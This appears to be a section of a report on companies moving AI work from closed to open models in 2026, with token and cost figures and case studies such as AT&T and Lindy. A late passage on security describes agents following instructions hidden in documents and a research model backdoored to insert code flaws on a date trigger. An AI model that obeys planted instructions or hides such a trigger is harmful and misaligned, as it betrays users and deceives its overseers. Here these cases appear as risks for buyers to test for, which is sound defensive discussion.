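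Most of the growth in 2026 came from new use. On OpenRouter, closed models processed about 3.7 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 55 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, nearly 15 times as many. Use of open models grew more than 100-fold, from a much smaller base. Total spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold from early January, and nearly three-quarters of it still went to closed models, so spending on them must have grown at least sixfold.

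Vercel reports that between June and July its gateway's volume rose by 59% and spending by 37%. Combining the growth in volume with each developer's monthly shares gives the change in that developer's volume.

| Developer | June share of tokens | July share of tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 29.8% | +48% |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | about 25% | +76% |
| Google | 24.0% | 10.7% | −29% |
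| OpenAI | 10.3% | 12.8% | +98% |

Anthropic's share fell, but its customers sent it nearly 50% more tokens than in June. Across all developers except the four open-model developers in Vercel's data, volume rose by about 43% and spending by about 30%. Kimi K3 also seems to have attracted new work, since use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly when K3 became available.

Google is the clearest case of replacement. Its volume fell by more than a quarter in a month when the gateway's total volume grew quickly. The change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half and DeepSeek's more than tripled. An open model probably took over work that a closed one had been doing. Google also accounted for most of the fall in the big closed developers' share of spending, but almost none of the share it lost went to DeepSeek.

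Some customers used a cheaper closed model instead. In July, 85% of OpenAI's extra volume on the gateway went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, which lowered the average cost of an OpenAI token to 58% of its June level. Anthropic had no comparable model, because its cheapest, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token. Anthropic customers who wanted to cut costs sharply had to send some work to another developer, although Anthropic still collected 65% of all spending that month.

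Businesses thus mostly used open models alongside closed ones, for new high-volume work and in place of some of the cheaper closed models. The evidence for replacement is weaker outside the gateways. Kharazian told Nolan's readers in August that the growth of open models had not yet noticeably reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Growth in AI spending slowed in the autumn. Kharazian reports that Ramp's customers spent only 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, the customers used about 29% more tokens. Token spending grew by 0.6% in November, as spending on Anthropic's models rose and spending on OpenAI's fell (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*). Some of the November slowdown came from the Thanksgiving holiday. Price cuts by closed developers would also hold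 spending down, so the slowdown is not good evidence that customers were switching to open models.

The most expensive closed models, Claude Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, together accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. Customer service, the work most open to cheaper competition, grew from 0.8% of the spending Ramp could classify in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks this kind of work suits fast, inexpensive models.

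## Companies that moved work to open models, and what held others back

Gateway figures show how many tokens moved to open models, but not why companies trusted a cheaper model with their work. AT&T, Lindy and Tinder have each publicly explained their reasons, though in very different amounts of detail. All the savings figures come from the companies themselves.

### AT&T

AT&T, the American telephone company, uses about 45 billion tokens a day, more than 20 times as many as the larger firm in the earlier examples. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that the company had relied on Anthropic and OpenAI for customer service, call transcription and coding. As costs rose, its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, looked for cheaper alternatives.

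AT&T began its move to open models with its oldest applications. Mark Austin, a vice-president in its data office, explained why in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*. Open models are generally thought to be six to ten months behind the best closed ones, so an open model should by now match any closed model that AT&T deployed more than a year ago. Those older models process about a quarter of the company's tokens, and Austin expects to replace them with at most small changes to the prompts. AT&T also found that seven applications, mostly ones that sort things into categories, don't need a language model.

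For other work, AT&T built a router that chooses a model for each request, and tests the router's choices on thousands of scored tasks. The router takes stored input into account, because a model that takes over partway through a long job has to reread everything at full price. If a coding session has built up 200,000 tokens, rereading them costs 8 cents with a closed model that charges $0.40 per million tokens for stored input, but 10.6 cents with an open model that charges $0.53 per million for new input. Switching to the open model would then save money only if the session continued for a while.

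AT&T now uses open models to summarise and analyse all its customer service calls, according to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*. It also trained a version of Google's open Gemma model on telecoms data to help find faults in its network. Programmers still use the best closed models to write code but can use open ones to summarise code that colleagues have submitted (Gergely, in *The Pulse*).

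It is unclear how much of AT&T's AI work runs on open models. On 12 August, Markus put the share at about 25% of all AI use. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reported 40%, but only for employees' queries. By September, Markus was giving 40% for all the company's AI use, up from 20% in May. The targets also differ, with 60% given for within months, 70% for within a year and 80% for some later date.

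The savings figures also measure different things. AT&T reports savings of 80% to 90% in certain applications, and of up to 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks after it began using a router. Gergely describes the 56% as a cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, but Austin was talking only about some tasks. AT&T has the more modest aim of keeping its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat, according to Holmes in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

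Austin told Fierce Network that total costs had stayed fairly flat while use rose from 8 billion tokens a day last year to 45 billion. If so, the average token became about 82% cheaper. Open models can't account for that whole drop, because even if 40% of the tokens had cost nothing, paying last year's price for the other 60% would have more than tripled the bill. AT&T must also have paid much less per token for closed models, perhaps because of price cuts, smaller models or more cached input.

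### Lindy

Lindy, a start-up of about 25 people, sells an AI assistant for email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Anthropic had become Lindy's largest expense, ahead of payroll. In June 2026 Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which was "10x cheaper" and had saved millions of dollars.

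Lindy's engineers describe a less complete move. Škvorc writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that the company moved most of its traffic, some of it from Google's Gemini, and cut the cost of that traffic by about 90%. Customers can still choose Claude Sonnet, and Lindy can use it for requests that need a stronger model.

Lindy's engineers first replayed real tasks with several open models. They also tried the same model on more than one host and found that its scores varied by host. Škvorc suspects that some hosts were running compressed versions or had software faults. The engineers chose DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they rent from Atlas Cloud, and adjusted the prompts until its test scores roughly matched those of the old models.

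They then gave the new model to a small share of users, including Lindy's own staff, and increased the share as long as the results held up. They ran automatic tests on live requests and tracked whether customers kept using the product. Škvorc recommends collecting at least a few weeks of such data, because a customer who finds the assistant slightly worse may use it less without complaining.

### Tinder and other companies

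The Financial Times reported on 27 September 2026 that AI costs at the dating app Tinder had risen from an annual rate of about $1 million in January to $10 million in July, according to 이 (2026), *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*. Tinder has begun sending some requests from non-technical users to open models. It hasn't said how it tested the models or how much it saved.

Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, considers the best closed models already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks and doesn't want its AI spending to rise tenfold again, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Switching to a cheaper model can offset such a rise only once. If Tinder's use grew tenfold again and it moved everything to a model that cost 90% less, its bill would stay at $10 million a year.

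Other companies have published results that sound just as impressive but are hard to compare. The figures for Uber and Pinterest come from Gergely. Those for Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, come from *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). DoorDash's comments come from Fortune (2026).

| Company | What it did | Reported result | Difficulty |
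|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Used open models for some coding work | Cost per session fell by 52% | It made many other changes at the same time |
| Pinterest | Trained open models on its own data | Cost per transaction is under 8% of a comparable closed model's | It didn't compare the cost with an earlier bill |
| Harvey | Built a model on Kimi K3 | Gross margin rose from −50% in June to above zero | Closed models also became cheaper that summer |
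| DoorDash | Used a model from Moonshot | "Better quality" at a "cheaper cost" | It gave no figures |

Harvey had the most urgent reason to act. Its gross margin of −50% meant it spent $1.50 on direct costs for every dollar of sales. To make a gross profit without raising prices, it had to cut those costs by more than a third.

How much Uber would save by moving code review to an open model depends on which closed model it replaces. The most expensive open model it tested cost $0.30 per review, against $2.50 for the most expensive closed model and $0.50 for the cheapest closed one. Replacing the most expensive closed model with that open model would save 88%, but switching to the cheapest closed model would already save 80%. Moving from there to the open model would cut the remaining cost by 40%.

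### Companies still testing

In August 2026, SmartBear, which makes tools for software teams, was still deciding whether to move work to open models. Fitz Nowlan, its vice-president of AI and architecture, told Kulp that the company had spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do, without worrying much about the cost. It now has uses it wants to keep for years and is testing whether open models could do the same work for less. Nowlan also hopes for faster answers and wants to avoid the risk that a model developer will launch a product that competes with SmartBear's.

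Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said that open models were among the top three subjects clients raised, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point." The research firm Gartner said the same month that open models accounted for less than 10% of business uses of AI. It expects that share to exceed 50% within two years.

These remarks are compatible with the gateway figures, because a few companies like AT&T can account for a great many tokens. Executives' talk about open models also seems to be growing faster than adoption. In August and September, they mentioned open models about six times as often on earnings calls and at investor conferences as a year earlier, according to the research platform AlphaSense.

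### Going back to a closed model

Clear examples of companies that moved to an open model and then returned to a closed one are hard to find. The closest is an earlier trial at Lindy. Kimi K2.5 did well when engineers replayed stored tasks, but it failed almost immediately when they gave it to a small group of real users. One user said the assistant seemed to have had "a brain surgery overnight." Lindy dropped Kimi and later chose another open model.

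The shortage of examples of companies giving up on open models is weak evidence that those that moved are satisfied. A company has little reason to announce a failed trial, and one that uses a gateway can send the work back to Claude without anyone outside noticing. Many of the moves are also only a few months old.

Crivello has said Lindy would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's cuts so far are far too small. At four input tokens per output token, Claude Sonnet 5 costs $3.60 per million tokens, about 21 times what DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash in April. OpenAI has a better chance of winning back a customer like Lindy, because GPT-6 Luna costs about the same as V4 Flash. Lindy would still have to test Luna and rewrite its prompts.

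### Quality on difficult work

Some companies have decided that a cheaper model would cost them more overall. Jon Gordner runs Comment.io, a new company building a document editor for programmers and AI agents. He told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if the team had to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. At $1,000 per working day, that work would cost $10,000 to $15,000. If Comment.io spent $2,000 a month on closed models and an open model cut that bill by 90%, the savings would take about six to eight months to cover the extra work.

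Gordner also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens at a large discount through monthly subscriptions. Comment.io plans to look at open models when the discounts end. Smartsheet, which sells project management software, also favours closed models for now but may later send simple tasks to open ones.

AT&T reports that quality fell by only 2% on the tasks where its router cut costs by up to 56%. Whether the savings justify that drop depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a coding task cost $2 before and the router saves $1.12 of that. If a 2% fall in quality means one more failure in every 50 tasks, AT&T saves $56 for each extra failure. It would then save money overall only if a programmer who costs $125 an hour could fix each one in under 27 minutes.

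Quality is a much weaker objection to open models for narrower work. Pinterest says open models trained on its own data perform better than closed ones for its purposes. Tanium, a cybersecurity company, found that an open model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab matched closed models on some tasks. A business can therefore move much of its work to open models, provided it can tell in advance which requests are difficult.

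### Staff and security reviews

AT&T has about 100,000 employees and trained its telecoms model partly to give its staff experience of building and adapting models. Lindy, with about 25 people, was able to use DeepSeek because it rented the model from a host. A company short of specialists therefore has good reason not to run a model in-house, but less reason to avoid renting one. Lindy did have an advantage over the insurer, because AI is its whole product and its engineers already knew how to test models on real tasks.

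Harman Kaur, Tanium's chief technology officer, described the decisions a company faces at the start, such as which model to use, where to run it and which tasks to begin with. The company also has to make sure the model files are safe, because some older formats for storing weights can hide code that runs when someone opens the file. A business should therefore download from a trusted source and use a format that holds only numbers.

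Lindy found that the same model performed differently on different hosts, which suggests that a reviewer has to check the host and exact version as well as the model, and check again when either changes. Large companies can spread the cost of a review over many uses. A $30,000 review would add $200 to the cost of each of AT&T's roughly 150 applications, but a firm with a single application would have to recover the full amount from it.

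### Chinese services and Chinese weights

AT&T runs open models from the American companies Google, Meta and Nvidia. It has studied Chinese models, but Markus told Tan in September that it wasn't using them. Kaur thinks Chinese models tend to perform better, but doesn't know whether Tanium should offer them to its customers. But other American companies were adding Chinese models to the ones they already used, according to *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026), at a time when a million words cost $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek.

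The risks depend largely on where the model runs. If the insurer rents DeepSeek's model from DeepSeek, its customers' letters go to a company bound by Chinese law, including a 2017 law requiring organisations to support state intelligence work. The insurer also has to trust DeepSeek not to pass the letters to anyone else. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating claims by Anthropic that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent users' prompts and data to Claude. If the claims are true, customers of the two services may not have known that their data was going to an American company.

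Lindy avoids this problem by renting DeepSeek's model from an American company that runs it in the United States. The model's weights just determine what text comes out, so only the surrounding software can send data to China. An agent that can browse the web or send email could send data out, so the insurer should limit which addresses its agent can reach, whatever model it uses.

Running the weights on trusted machines doesn't change how the model behaves. Nowlan doubts political bias would matter much for the technical tasks SmartBear has in mind, but one experiment suggests it can affect code. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of its baseline tests, and in 27% when told the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training.

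An agent also has to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads, such as a line in a customer's letter telling it to forward the whole file. In a 2025 US government test, agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. Both tests used models that are now old, so the insurer would need to repeat them on the version it planned to use.

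Deliberate sabotage would be harder to detect. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that any Chinese developer has sabotaged a model, and an American developer could do so too. But buyers can't rule out sabotage by inspecting the weights, so they should have someone check important code before using it.

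### Government restrictions

Most of the early bans targeted DeepSeek's app and online service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Soon afterwards, Taiwan and Australia barred government bodies from using its products, and several American states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek from government devices. None of the government-use bans applies to a private insurer that runs the weights itself.

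In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products but made an exception for open-source models that users can inspect and run locally, with no connection to DeepSeek's servers.

The US defence policy law passed in December 2025 is stricter. It directs the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors can't avoid the ban by moving the model to an American server. AT&T has large government contracts, which may be part of the reason it has kept to American models, though it hasn't said so.

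Members of Congress have proposed wider limits. A Senate bill from January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology from China, which could affect private companies. A narrower bill from June 2025 would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese AI in most cases. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) still described an outright American ban on Chinese models only as a possibility, and American hosts and gateways kept offering them through the autumn. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August that restricting foreign open models wouldn't be effective. Meta might well gain customers from such a restriction, so he wasn't simply promoting its products.

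A future ban is a risk, but it has to be fairly likely before it outweighs the saving. Suppose the smaller firm in the earlier examples thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to give up its Chinese model within a year and spend $150,000 on moving again. The expected cost is $30,000, while GLM-5.2 saves the firm about $190,000 a year compared with Claude Opus 5.5 at October prices. The firm could reduce the risk by testing an American open model as a replacement, which it may need anyway if China's proposed export controls delay new releases.

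### Why regulated firms appear on both sides

Banks and hospitals are among the businesses most interested in open models, because they can run one without sending records to an outside company. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, has an internal chat system that sends each request to an open or a closed model depending on how sensitive it is, and some company data goes only to models on private machines. Scott Wallace, one of its directors, said customer data never enters an outside company's leading model, according to 机器之心.

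Markus gave a similar reason for AT&T's choice. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train their models on business customers' data, but some companies don't want to rely on that promise. By running an open model on its own machines, AT&T can control what goes into it and what comes out.

A regulated firm has to show who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the United States, a hospital that lets an outside company process patient records needs a contract requiring the company to protect them. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks and insurers to have contracts with their technology suppliers, including the right to inspect suppliers that do important work. Large cloud companies and closed developers have staff and standard documents for such contracts, while a developer that only publishes weights doesn't sign any. Taboga counts this kind of contractual trust among the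 advantages that protect closed sellers.

The contract may protect the buyer less than it expects, because sellers of software and AI services commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees and don't promise that a model's answers are correct. If the insurer paid $100,000 a year for a closed model and a wrong answer about flood cover cost it $5 million, it could probably recover no more than $100,000. Indemnities for copyright claims can cover more, but some sellers offer those for open models too. The insurer mainly gets a supplier that must report security failures, answer an auditor's questions and fix the service.

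Renting an open model from an approved cloud company can give the insurer much of this, but the insurer still has to judge whether the model's answers are good enough. Renting might suit routine letters that a clerk reads before they go out. For medical records that must stay in the building, the insurer would need its own server and staff who could explain the system to a regulator.
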